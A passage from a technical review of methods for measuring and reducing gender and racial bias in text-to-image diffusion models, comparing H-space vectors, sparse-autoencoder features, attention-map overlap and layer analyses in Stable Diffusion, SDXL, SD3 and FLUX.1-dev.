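Using more clusters also reduced imbalances in race (from 0.387 to 0.237) and age (from 0.488 to 0.272), but Parihar and colleagues' method, which uses labels, reduced both further. The clusters often mixed several attributes, and Vardhana and colleagues acknowledge that some may not match any recognisable concept.

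The paper calls the method fully unsupervised, but CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its measure of image similarity comes from human descriptions. An even spread over CLIP's clusters also isn't necessarily fair. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", the method reduced the number of scenes without people from 20 to 16 out of 32, and it is unclear why half would be the right share.

### Adding a learned vector

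Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, made the change to $h$ directly, without a classifier. To find a vector for "female", they generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a woman". They added noise to these images and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it again with the prompt "a photo of a person". Since this prompt doesn't mention gender, the method can reduce the error by putting the missing information into a vector $c$, which it adds to $h$:

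$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y^-), c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $y^-$ is the prompt without the gender word, and the network's weights stay fixed. The result is a single vector for all timesteps. To balance a profession, the program picks the male or the female vector at random for each image.

Li and colleagues tested this on 36 professions from WinoBias, a benchmark for gender stereotypes. They measured bias with the deviation ratio, which for two groups is $2\lvert p - \tfrac{1}{2}\rvert$, where $p$ is one group's share of the images. For gender, the average ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.17, which means the larger gender's average share dropped from 84% to about 59%. Some of the remaining deviation is due to chance, since a perfectly balanced model would still score about 0.07 with 150 images per profession. For race, with three groups, the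 ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.23.

The size of the reduction varied widely between professions. Mechanics and construction workers both started at 1.00, meaning that all images of each profession showed the same gender. The same vectors brought mechanics down to 0.14 but construction workers only to 0.80, which means that 90% still had the same gender. Nurses went from 1.00 to 0.62, and hairdressers from 0.92 to 0.72. The smaller reductions may be because the later layers still receive the profession word, such as "nurse", through cross-attention and partly undo the change. The vectors may also be too weak for these professions, since Li and colleagues used them without scaling.

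Two professions with identical image counts can therefore differ in how hard it is to shift the model's default. Counting images can't show this difference, but an H-space score might. A researcher could test this by measuring how much each profession's vector has to grow before half the images change gender, and comparing the result with $\Delta$.

Work since these early experiments has mostly changed how the vectors are trained. In 2024, *Concept Denoising Score Matching for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* introduced a training objective that moves the network's prediction for a neutral prompt towards its prediction for a prompt that names the group. It reports nearly 50% less biased and harmful output than earlier methods, without training on specific professions. *RespoDiff* (2025) added a second trained module to keep the image faithful to the prompt and reports a further improvement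 of about 20% in fairness and safety scores.

The more recent *Learning Where It Matters* argues that existing H-space methods mix an attribute with unrelated features because they learn it from the entire image. For example, if the generated women more often stand in front of a blurred garden, the "female" vector will partly encode the garden. This would affect measurement as well, because the vector for "a female doctor" in a bias score would also include unrelated features.

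### Scaling individual features

Shi and colleagues tried to separate gender from such side effects with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. The encoder computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the $k$ largest, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from those:

$$s = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

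Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to make $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something specific. There were 4,096 features for the face model, with 32 active at a time, and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion.

The next step is to find the features related to gender. Shi and colleagues used a classifier $F$ that estimates the probability of a group from $h$, and gave each feature the score

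$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + a(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,da$$

where $s'$ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The score is the feature's share of the change in $F$ between the baseline and the actual values. If a feature rises from 0 to 5 and each unit adds 0.02 to the probability of "male", its score is 0.1. They added up the scores over 1,000 images and, in the face model, selected the 30 highest-scoring features.

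This score shows only which features the classifier relies on, not whether the diffusion model uses them. The evidence for that comes from the last step, in which Shi and colleagues multiplied the selected features and added the difference back into $h$. For gender, factors of 1.4 to 1.5 were enough to change the generated images. The face model normally generates about three men for every seven women, and the intervention could even out or reverse that ratio.

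Their comparison with simpler selection methods is the most useful result for anyone who relies on cosine distance. Selecting the most active values of $h$, instead of those the classifier relied on, reduced the fairness discrepancy for gender only from 0.226 to 0.190. Selecting the most active sparse features increased it to 0.303, while selecting the features with the highest scores reduced it to 0.002. Large values contribute most to cosine distance, but in this comparison they were a poor indicator of what determines gender.

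Shi and colleagues found that several individual features contributed to perceived gender, including short hair and a moustache. A feature for a side pose was linked to both gender and age, because the model often generated older men in that pose. Even after this separation, gender in H-space consists of several traits and overlaps with age.

### The size of the changes and their cost

The table converts the published scores for Stable Diffusion into the average share of the larger gender. The shares based on fairness discrepancy are approximate, because that score uses the classifier's probabilities instead of counts of people. A lower FID is better.

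| Method | Prompts | Larger gender before | Larger gender after | Image quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parihar and colleagues | People in general | 72% | 52% | FID 72.37, then 70.69 |
| Vardhana and colleagues, two clusters | Faces | 72% | 51% | FID 72.37, then 70.52 |
| Vardhana and colleagues, more clusters | Faces | 72% | 51% | FID 72.37, then 87.08 |
| Li and colleagues | 36 professions | 84% | 59% | Match with prompt (CLIP score) 27.51, then 27.33 |
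| Shi and colleagues | 4 professions | 90% | 53% | FID 120.06, then 112.83 |

The apparent improvements in quality call for some caution because Parihar and colleagues compared their images with a gender-balanced set of real photographs. A batch with equal numbers of men and women is closer to such a set even if no single picture looks better. The increase to 87.08 with more clusters is clearer evidence of damage. Vardhana and colleagues also found that making five corrections per timestep instead of one hardly improved the gender balance but raised FID from 70.52 to 88.32.

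Results also depend heavily on who runs the test. Shi and colleagues tested the earlier methods on generated images of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The more common gender made up about 66% of the images with Parihar and colleagues' method and 72% with Li and colleagues' vectors. The prompts were different, and researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own. But the near-perfect balance reported in the original papers clearly doesn't carry over to every setting.

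Race was harder to change with sparse features. Shi and colleagues multiplied the features for Black people by five, but this reduced Stable Diffusion's fairness discrepancy for race only from 0.558 to 0.401. Li and colleagues' vectors reached 0.175 in the same test. Information in the bottleneck can therefore influence perceived race in Stable Diffusion, although swapping $h$ in a face model left skin colour mostly unchanged. The later layers could well produce a skin tone in response to information about race in $h$.

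### Adding "woman" minus "man"

Zeng and colleagues ran a simpler intervention to check their vectors. They extracted $h$ for "a portrait of a woman" and "a portrait of a man", subtracted the second from the first, and added the difference to $h$ while the model generated images of a king, a farmer and a scientist. In the published pictures, all three men became women. The king example is a reference to a well-known word-embedding result, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

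They also added the average vector of a cluster of captions, such as the cluster about square plates or the one about pots, and the dishes in the pictures took on the corresponding shape. Adding both averages combined the two shapes, and subtracting the average for square plates removed the square shape.

This is encouraging because the vectors come straight from prompts, with no training. It agrees with their check that an offset from the consistency model works in the ordinary model. But in both cases the evidence is a few pictures without a success rate. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change is specific to gender.

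The cluster averages are a weaker test of what each cluster means. An average of whole vectors includes the square plate and everything else that all food captions share. Subtracting the average of all food captions first would isolate the plate.

### Why a successful edit doesn't validate a distance

These interventions show that some directions in H-space affect perceived gender, but not that a model's ordinary bias passes through the bottleneck. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues found that replacing $h$ in Stable Diffusion with the $h$ of another prompt had almost no visible effect. The two findings are compatible because a vector trained to change gender can push $h$ much further in that direction than a change of prompt normally would.

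A swap with gendered prompts would measure how much normally passes through. A researcher could generate "a doctor" but insert, at every timestep, the $h$ that the same seed produces for "a female doctor". The share of the prompt's effect that passes through the bottleneck is then

$$M = \frac{p_{\text{swap}} - p_0}{p_f - p_0}$$

where $p_0$, $p_f$ and $p_{\text{swap}}$ are the shares of women with the neutral prompt, with the female prompt and after the swap. If these were 45%, 100% and 56%, $M$ would be 20%, and the other routes through the network would account for most of the effect.

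Even a high $M$ would not justify taking the cosine over the whole vector. Suppose the first value of $h$ controls gender, with positive values for women, and the second controls the background. The neutral prompt gives (0.5, 5), the male version (−1, 5) and the female version (1, 2). An intervention that raises the first value of the male version by 2 would succeed in turning the man into a woman. The neutral vector is also on the female side. But because the female version has a different background value, the neutral vector's cosine distance is 0.044 from the male version and 0.066 from the female one, so $\Delta$ is positive and indicates a male default.

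### Calibrating distances with a classifier

A trained classifier avoids this problem by giving weight only to values that help to predict gender. Its output is a probability, which a researcher can check directly, since about 70% of the images it rates as 70% likely to show a woman should show one. But it needs labelled examples and can only detect the groups in its labels. An untrained distance works for any prompt, including one about chopsticks, but a researcher can't know in advance what a value of 0.02 means.

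One could combine them by fitting a curve that converts $\Delta$ into a share of women, using professions whose images someone has already counted. This would correct the zero point and the scale, but it still could not separate doctors from chefs in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Using the classifier's weights inside the comparison could do more. If $w$ is the classifier's direction from male to female, the position of the neutral prompt between its two gendered versions is

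$$q = \frac{w\cdot(h_0 - h_m)}{w\cdot(h_f - h_m)}$$

A value of 0 means the neutral prompt matches the male version along this direction, and 1 means it matches the female version. In the example with the background, $w$ is (1, 0) and $q$ is 0.75, which correctly places the neutral prompt on the female side. If the neutral vector is a blend of the two versions with weight $p$ on the female one, then $q$, unlike $\Delta$, equals $p$ no matter how far apart the two versions are.

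$w$ would also capture hairstyles, smiles and whatever else distinguishes men from women in the training images. Haas and colleagues' projection could remove some of these features if they were labelled too. The training images should resemble those generated from the prompts under study, because a classifier trained on celebrity portraits failed in Stable Diffusion. A suitable set might be a few thousand images generated from neutral prompts about many professions, including ambiguous cases, and labelled by people. To test $q$, the researcher would exclude some professions from training and check whether $q$ predicts their image shares better than $\Delta$ does.

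The classifier would have to be trained on the same kind of $h$ used to compute the distances, which for Zeng and colleagues' method means $h$ from the first step of the consistency model. If every training image of a woman came from a prompt with the word "female", the classifier could learn to detect the word instead of the person, and its predictions for "a doctor" would be unreliable. Each diffusion model also needs its own classifier, since $h$ has 16 times as many values in SDXL as in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

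## Comparison with measuring images, text embeddings and attention

Besides $h$, a researcher can look for gender bias in the text embedding, in the U-Net's cross-attention layers and in the finished picture.

| Measurement | Access needed | Categories it can test | Other models it relies on | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting images | Permission to generate images | Groups that software or people can recognise | A classifier, unless people do the labelling | Share of images that appear to show each group |
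| Text embedding distance | The text encoder | Anything a prompt can name | None | Which group's prompt the encoder places closest to the neutral one |
| Overlap of attention maps | The whole model, during full generation | Anything a word can name | None | How far a profession and a gender influence the same pixels |
| H-space distance | The U-Net and text encoder, for one run per prompt and seed | Anything a prompt can name | The consistency add-on | Which group's activation is closest to the neutral one, with all its associated traits |

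### Images and the software that labels them

Unlike the internal measurements, counting images works on any model that accepts prompts, and a result like "25% women" is easy to understand. Its drawback is that the labels can be wrong. This is usually a minor problem for men and women, since CLIP agreed with Zeng and colleagues' hand labels 96% of the time, but it can be much worse for race.

FairFace, the program that *BAFIS* used to classify gender and ethnicity, comes from a dataset with seven racial categories, which *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) lists as Black, East Asian, Indian, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White. None of these fits Native American people, so FairFace can't label them correctly. *Probing intrinsic bias* (2026), a study of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, found that 69% of the Native American faces SDXL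 generated went undetected, and that FairFace misclassified many of the rest.

Suppose a model generates 100 portraits, ten of them of Native American people, and the software detects all 90 of the other faces. It would detect only about three of the Native American faces and assign them to other races, so its results would include no Native American people. The percentages, calculated from the roughly 93 detected faces, would still add up to 100, so the results would not show the error.

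If faces were missed because SDXL tends to draw Native American people in profile or with their faces partly covered, the 69% could itself be a sign of stereotyping. People could check this by looking at the images.

H-space has no fixed list of categories, so researchers can use it to test more groups. They can extract a vector for "a Native American doctor" as easily as for "a male doctor". But to check whether the resulting distances match the images, they still need labels, and people would have to provide them because FairFace can't label this group.

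Even human labels are limited, because generated people have no identity beyond their appearance, whereas real people can state their own gender or race. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) make this point in *Bias Begets Bias* and propose using the model's own representation instead, so that the images it produces for "female doctor" define what counts as a female doctor. H-space scores take the same approach. This avoids a classifier's errors, but it also builds any stereotype in the model's images of female doctors into the definition.

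Software that scores how well an image matches its prompt can also introduce bias. Kuchlous and colleagues tested CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure this match, on images of medical professionals. On average, images of men scored 0.02 higher than images of women for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A model that drew only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one. Li and colleagues' H-space vectors slightly lowered the average CLIP score, and because of this bias, some of that loss could come from showing more women in male-dominated professions rather than from worse images.

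Kuchlous and colleagues' remedy is to compare each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keep the higher score. This score stayed roughly constant as they varied the proportion of men and women.

### Sampling settings

A count also depends on how the user runs the model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) generated images from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with Stable Diffusion 2.1, varying the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to judge whether each person was male. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%.

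Chance can't explain this, since even the smallest sample had 673 images and a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Image quality might explain part of it. Images made in very few steps look worse, and Roos and colleagues discarded those without a single clearly visible face. But the quality score soon levelled off while the share of men kept rising.

They suggest that taking few steps causes early numerical errors, which push some images towards rarer results. Later steps correct the visible flaws without undoing the change in gender.

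The guidance scale had a similar effect in small models trained on faces and coloured digits. Weak guidance produced less bias than the training data contained, and strong guidance produced more. The test did not include Stable Diffusion, but *Exploring Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion* also identifies excessive correlation between the prompt and the diffusion process as a key source of bias.

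Zeng and colleagues' method can't detect either effect because it uses a single step and a fixed guidance scale. Its score for lawyers is the same whether a user generates images in 6 steps or 250. This is a disadvantage for predicting what users will see, but a score that doesn't depend on these settings may be more convenient for comparing professions within a model.

Roos and colleagues favour using a very large number of steps to see what a model has learned, because this follows the denoising equations most exactly. A latent consistency model is trained to predict the end of that exact path in one step, so its H-space might correspond best to images made in many steps. A researcher could test this by counting images generated with different numbers of steps and checking which counts the H-space scores predict best.

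### When a biased text embedding leads to biased images

Kuchlous and colleagues also studied when a bias in the text embedding must carry over to the images. They write $e(b)$ for the embedding of a neutral prompt $b$, such as "nurse", and $e(a_1+b)$ for the embedding of the same prompt with an attribute, such as "female nurse". Their theorem starts from the condition

$$\lVert e(b) - e(a_1+b)\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}\,L}$$

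where $T$ is the length of the denoising process and $L$ limits how strongly the network's prediction can react to a change in the embedding. If the condition holds, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a_1+b}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a_2+b}) \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of images for each prompt and $a_2$ is the other attribute, such as "male". The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no images in common. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the images for "nurse" would be almost the same as those for "female nurse" and have little in common with those for "male nurse".

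In the proof, if two embeddings are a distance $d$ apart, the network's predictions for the same noisy image differ by at most $Ld$. These differences add up over the denoising process, so the divergence between the two image distributions is at most $TL^2d^2$. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is then at most $\sqrt{TL^2d^2/2}$, which is less than $\varepsilon$ under the condition above. The result for "male nurse" also requires that the images for the two gendered prompts hardly overlap.

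The condition is very strict, as Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge. With $T = 1{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two embeddings can be at most 0.0032 apart. The theorem also requires the embeddings to be close in absolute terms, so it doesn't cover the usual case, in which "nurse" is somewhat closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse" but clearly separate from both. It therefore doesn't establish their broader conclusion that a model can be balanced only if its text embeddings are unbiased.

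They also tested the relationship on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images of 146 professions. For each profession, they divided the cosine similarity between the neutral and male embeddings by the similarity between the neutral and female embeddings. This ratio correlated only mildly with the share of images showing men. The correlation was much weaker than the one between $\Delta$ and the image shares in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable because the ten professions in that experiment were so few and so different.

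### An experiment with balanced training images

A correlation can't separate the text encoder's influence from that of the training images, which are also skewed. Kuchlous and colleagues therefore trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic images of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with women making up half of each group. The word embeddings came from news text and were biased. "Nurse" had a cosine similarity of 0.441 with "woman" and 0.255 with "man", while "philosopher" had 0.176 with "woman" and 0.290 with "man".

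The trained model showed women in 59.6% of its images of nurses, 50.4% of its images of people and 44.6% of its images of philosophers. These differences are in the same direction as those in the text embeddings. Each image of a female nurse had served as a training example for "woman", "nurse" and "person", so the network could apply some of what it learned about "woman" to "nurse", which has a nearby embedding.

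The evidence is weaker than Kuchlous and colleagues suggest when they say it confirms their hypothesis. Many of the 64-pixel images were too poor to label, which left 109 images of nurses and 130 of philosophers. With samples this small, the result for philosophers could easily be due to chance, and the result for nurses is borderline. The 15-point gap between the two is more convincing, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

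The effect was also modest, as a strong bias in the embedding produced only a 60:40 split, whereas Stable Diffusion's images often show 90% or more of the people in a profession as one gender. If the effect is similar in Stable Diffusion, the text encoder probably accounts for only part of the skew, but a small model trained on three categories is a poor basis for estimating how much.

### How much of an H-space score comes from the text encoder

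The neutral, male and female prompts share a seed, so any difference between their $h$ vectors must come from their text embeddings. It remains an open question whether the U-Net preserves the distances between these embeddings or changes them.

Two results, neither directly about H-space, suggest that the diffusion process changes the gender associations it receives from text embeddings. Wu and colleagues found profession sentences whose text embeddings were equally close to both genders but whose denoised latents leaned masculine. *Generated Bias*, which introduced separate measures for the diffusion stage and for amplification between text and image, also reports that the diffusion process itself contributes to gender bias.

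A first control would be to calculate $\Delta$ from both the text embeddings and H-space for all 146 professions, and then check whether adding the H-space score to the text score improves predictions of the image shares for professions left out of the fitting.

A second control would change the text embedding and measure the effect on $h$. The researcher would move the neutral embedding $e_0$ until it is equally far from the male embedding $e_m$ and the female embedding $e_f$:

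$$e_0' = e_0 - \left[\left(e_0 - \frac{e_m+e_f}{2}\right)\cdot u\right]u, \qquad u = \frac{e_f-e_m}{\lVert e_f-e_m\rVert}$$

This removes only the part of $e_0$ that leans towards one gender. The researcher would then run the U-Net on $e_0'$ with the same seeds and calculate a new score, $\Delta'$. The share of the original score that depends on the encoder's lean is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta'}{\Delta}$$

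If the score for doctors fell from 0.017 to 0.006, this share would be about 65%, and the remaining 35% would come from how the U-Net processes an embedding with no lean. If the score fell to zero, the U-Net would add nothing. For a profession such as teacher, whose score is already near zero, the ratio would be meaningless and the researcher should report $\Delta - \Delta'$ instead.

Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each token, so adding "female" before "doctor" moves every later word by one position and the embeddings no longer line up. Prompts such as "a person working as a doctor", with "woman" or "man" in place of "person", would avoid this. The researcher should also generate images from $e_0'$ to check whether they still show doctors and whether the gender split becomes more even.

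### Where attention to gender and profession overlaps

The cross-attention maps in *BiasMap* show where in the picture an association appears, which text embeddings and $\Delta$ don't. *BiasMap* first generates an image from a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". It then uses a second prompt that adds a gender or race term, and calculates which parts of the image would respond to that term. The second prompt doesn't change the image.

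For each word $a$, the method adds up the attention over all the blocks $i$, timesteps $t$ and attention heads $l$ of the U-Net:

$$M_a = \sum_{i,t,l} \text{resize}\big(A_{l,a}^{(i,t)}\big)$$

Here $A$ contains the attention that each position pays to the word, and resizing brings the maps from different blocks to the size of the image. The method then marks the pixels with the highest values. With the published threshold of 0.7, these are the top 30%. For a gender term with marked region $\bar M_a$ and a profession with marked region $\bar M_b$, the score is the intersection over union:

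$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\lvert \bar M_a \cap \bar M_b\rvert}{\lvert \bar M_a \cup \bar M_b\rvert}$$

An IoU of 1 means the two regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. Two unrelated regions that each cover 30% of the image would share 9% of it and together cover 51%, which gives an IoU of 0.18.

*BiasMap* tested 20 professions in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 images for each. It also measured the risk difference, which is the gap between the shares of men and women. The table converts this gap into the share of the more common gender.

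| Model or method | More common gender | Overlap of gender and profession (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 80% | 0.363 |
| Fair Diffusion, which varies the gender stated in the prompt | 57% | 0.393 |
| Intervention in H-space | 55% | 0.312 |
| *BiasMap*'s own correction | 74% | 0.215 |
| Fair Diffusion with *BiasMap*'s correction | 58% | 0.189 |

Fair Diffusion made the images much more balanced but slightly increased the overlap. *BiasMap*'s correction, which adjusts the noisy latent during generation to separate the two regions, greatly reduced the overlap but left most of the imbalance. The intervention in H-space produced the most even gender split and slightly reduced the overlap. The description of that intervention matches Li and colleagues' learned vectors, although the citation seems to point to Parihar and colleagues' classifier.

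*BiasMap* concludes that professions remain gendered inside the model even when the images are balanced. But overlap between gender and profession doesn't have to mean bias. In a portrait of a nurse, the same face depicts both the nurse and the person's gender, so some overlap is natural. Fair Diffusion also adds gender words to the prompt, which could easily draw more attention to gender. The overlap would show a stereotype only if it were higher for professions with a strong gender skew than for balanced ones.

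The score also has no direction, so an IoU of 0.4 doesn't show whether the model associates nurses with women or with men. The sign of $\Delta$ is meant to show this. The two measurements could complement each other. If $\Delta$ shows a male default for doctors, an attention map could help show whether the gender term influences the doctor's face, the white coat or the room in the background.

Attention maps also cover parts of the U-Net that H-space leaves out. In *BiasMap*, the overlap was highest in the outermost blocks, where the grid is 64 by 64, and lower towards the middle. H-space comes only from the middle block, so measuring it alone would miss the layers where this overlap is strongest. However, the comparison between blocks is not entirely fair, because an 8-by-8 map is too coarse to separate a face from a collar.

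### Comparing features from many layers

The other method in *Probing intrinsic bias* is more like an H-space measurement. It compares the U-Net's internal attention features for images generated with different attributes, but at many layers and timesteps instead of one. In SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity of these features at certain layers and timesteps correlated with the categories that external classifiers use. *Probing intrinsic bias* presents the method as a complement to classifiers, including for attributes they can't easily assess.

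A researcher who examines many layers can detect associations that bypass the middle block through the skip connections or enter later through cross-attention. But among dozens of layers and timesteps, a few will match a classifier's results by chance, so the researcher should choose the layer using some attributes and test it on others. For Native American faces, the test would again need people to label the images.

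Any method that compares a neutral prompt with a gendered one faces a more basic difficulty. The prompt "a female doctor" specifies the gender, while "a doctor" leaves the model to determine it. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* notes that these two processes might differ and looks for the layers responsible for the second. If different layers are involved, the middle block could respond strongly to the word "female" and still contain little information about which gender a neutral prompt will produce. Comparing $h$ between images of men and images of women generated from the same neutral prompts would test this.

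### An earlier search for hidden associations

Two years before Zeng and colleagues ranked their list of descriptors, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, found a way to search the text encoder's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Their method, Conceptor, generates 100 images of a concept such as "secretary", then looks for a weighted mix of tokens that lets the model reconstruct them:

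$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the embedding of a token, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $n$ is 50. A small network calculates the weights from the token embeddings. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and mixes in which a few tokens have most of the weight.

The tokens for "secretary" included "wife", "girl" and "ladies". Those for "opera singer" included "obese" and "fat", and those for "journalist" included "refugee" and "jews". Chefer and colleagues point out that some of these associations wouldn't be obvious from the images. To find the association between "journalist" and "jews" in H-space, a researcher would first have to think of testing for it.

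The mix of tokens was fairly stable, with 72 to 80% of the top ten staying the same when the search was repeated with three different training sets and starting values. But a token's effect depends on the others in the mix. "Link" on its own produces a video game character, while in the mix for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. A worrying token is therefore a reason to investigate further, for example by changing its weight and looking at the images. Conceptor also has to generate images and train a network for every concept, so it suits a close study of a few professions better than a ranking of thousands of prompts.

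### Generators without a bottleneck

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev are transformers and have no H-space. They divide the noisy latent into patches called visual tokens and process them together with the text tokens through a series of layers. The number of visual tokens stays the same throughout, so no layer has a smaller grid than the others. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to look for a similar structure in transformers. If they find one, they expect their comparisons, rankings and clustering to work there.

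Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, provide a possible starting point. They investigated which layers of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev matter most for stereotypes. They took pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race, and generated an image from each with the same seed. Then they generated the first image again, but during the early, noisiest part of the process they replaced the visual tokens' output at one layer with the output from the second image. The score for layer $l$ is

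$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}\big(x_l^{(s\leftarrow t)}, x^{(t)}\big)$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the second image, $x_l^{(s\leftarrow t)}$ is the altered first image, and LPIPS measures how different two images look. A high score means that changing this one layer made the first image look much more like the second.

A few layers scored much higher than the rest: layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues call these layers semantic binding hubs. They conclude from the attention patterns that the early hubs set up the rough structure of the image, the middle ones (especially layer 18 in FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3) bring in the attribute from the text, and the late ones spread it across the image.

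The scores don't isolate gender or race, because LPIPS compares whole images. A layer that controls the pose or background could also score highly if these differ between the two prompts. Repeating the test with prompts that differ in something unrelated, such as the colour of a wall, would show whether the same layers score highly. The analysis of the middle hubs also used prompts that stated the attribute, so it shows where the word "female" takes effect. This may not be where the model determines a doctor's gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

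Another experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 did include neutral prompts. Chen and colleagues used three versions of each prompt: one with only the occupation, one with the stereotypical attribute and one with the opposite attribute. They compared the neutral version's text features with those of the other two throughout generation, much as $\Delta$ compares three values of $h$. The neutral features moved closer to the stereotypical ones early on and stayed there.

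In transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3, text and visual tokens influence each other, so the text features can change while the model generates the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a U-Net, the text embedding stays the same throughout. Chen and colleagues believe that a stereotype emerging in the image feeds back into the text features and strengthens itself. In support, they report that altering only the visual tokens disrupts this process. If they are right, measuring the text encoder's output would reveal less about Stable Diffusion 3 than about a U-Net model.

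They also learned a vector for each hub layer and added it to the visual tokens to change the gender or race of the people shown. They report that this produced more diverse images than existing methods did for 100 occupations they hadn't used to find the layers or learn the vectors. As with interventions in H-space, this success doesn't show that a distance between the layers' ordinary values measures bias.

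A researcher could still try such a distance, for example by saving FLUX.1-dev's visual tokens at layer 18 for the neutral, male and female prompts and calculating $\Delta$ from them. Two difficulties are likely. First, diffusion transformers usually process a 1,024-pixel image as 64 by 64 tokens, compared with 8 by 8 positions in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a position-by-position comparison would be much more sensitive to layout. Averaging the tokens first might work better. Second, the important layers differ between models, so the researcher would have to locate them in each one, whereas in a U-Net the middle block is known from the architecture.

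Companies with closed models, such as Midjourney, don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't extract activations, attention maps or text embeddings, whatever architecture the models use. *Generated Bias* still compared Stable Diffusion 2 with the closed DALL·E 2 and found more gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2. Only the company, or auditors it gives access to the network, could measure a closed model's H-space score.
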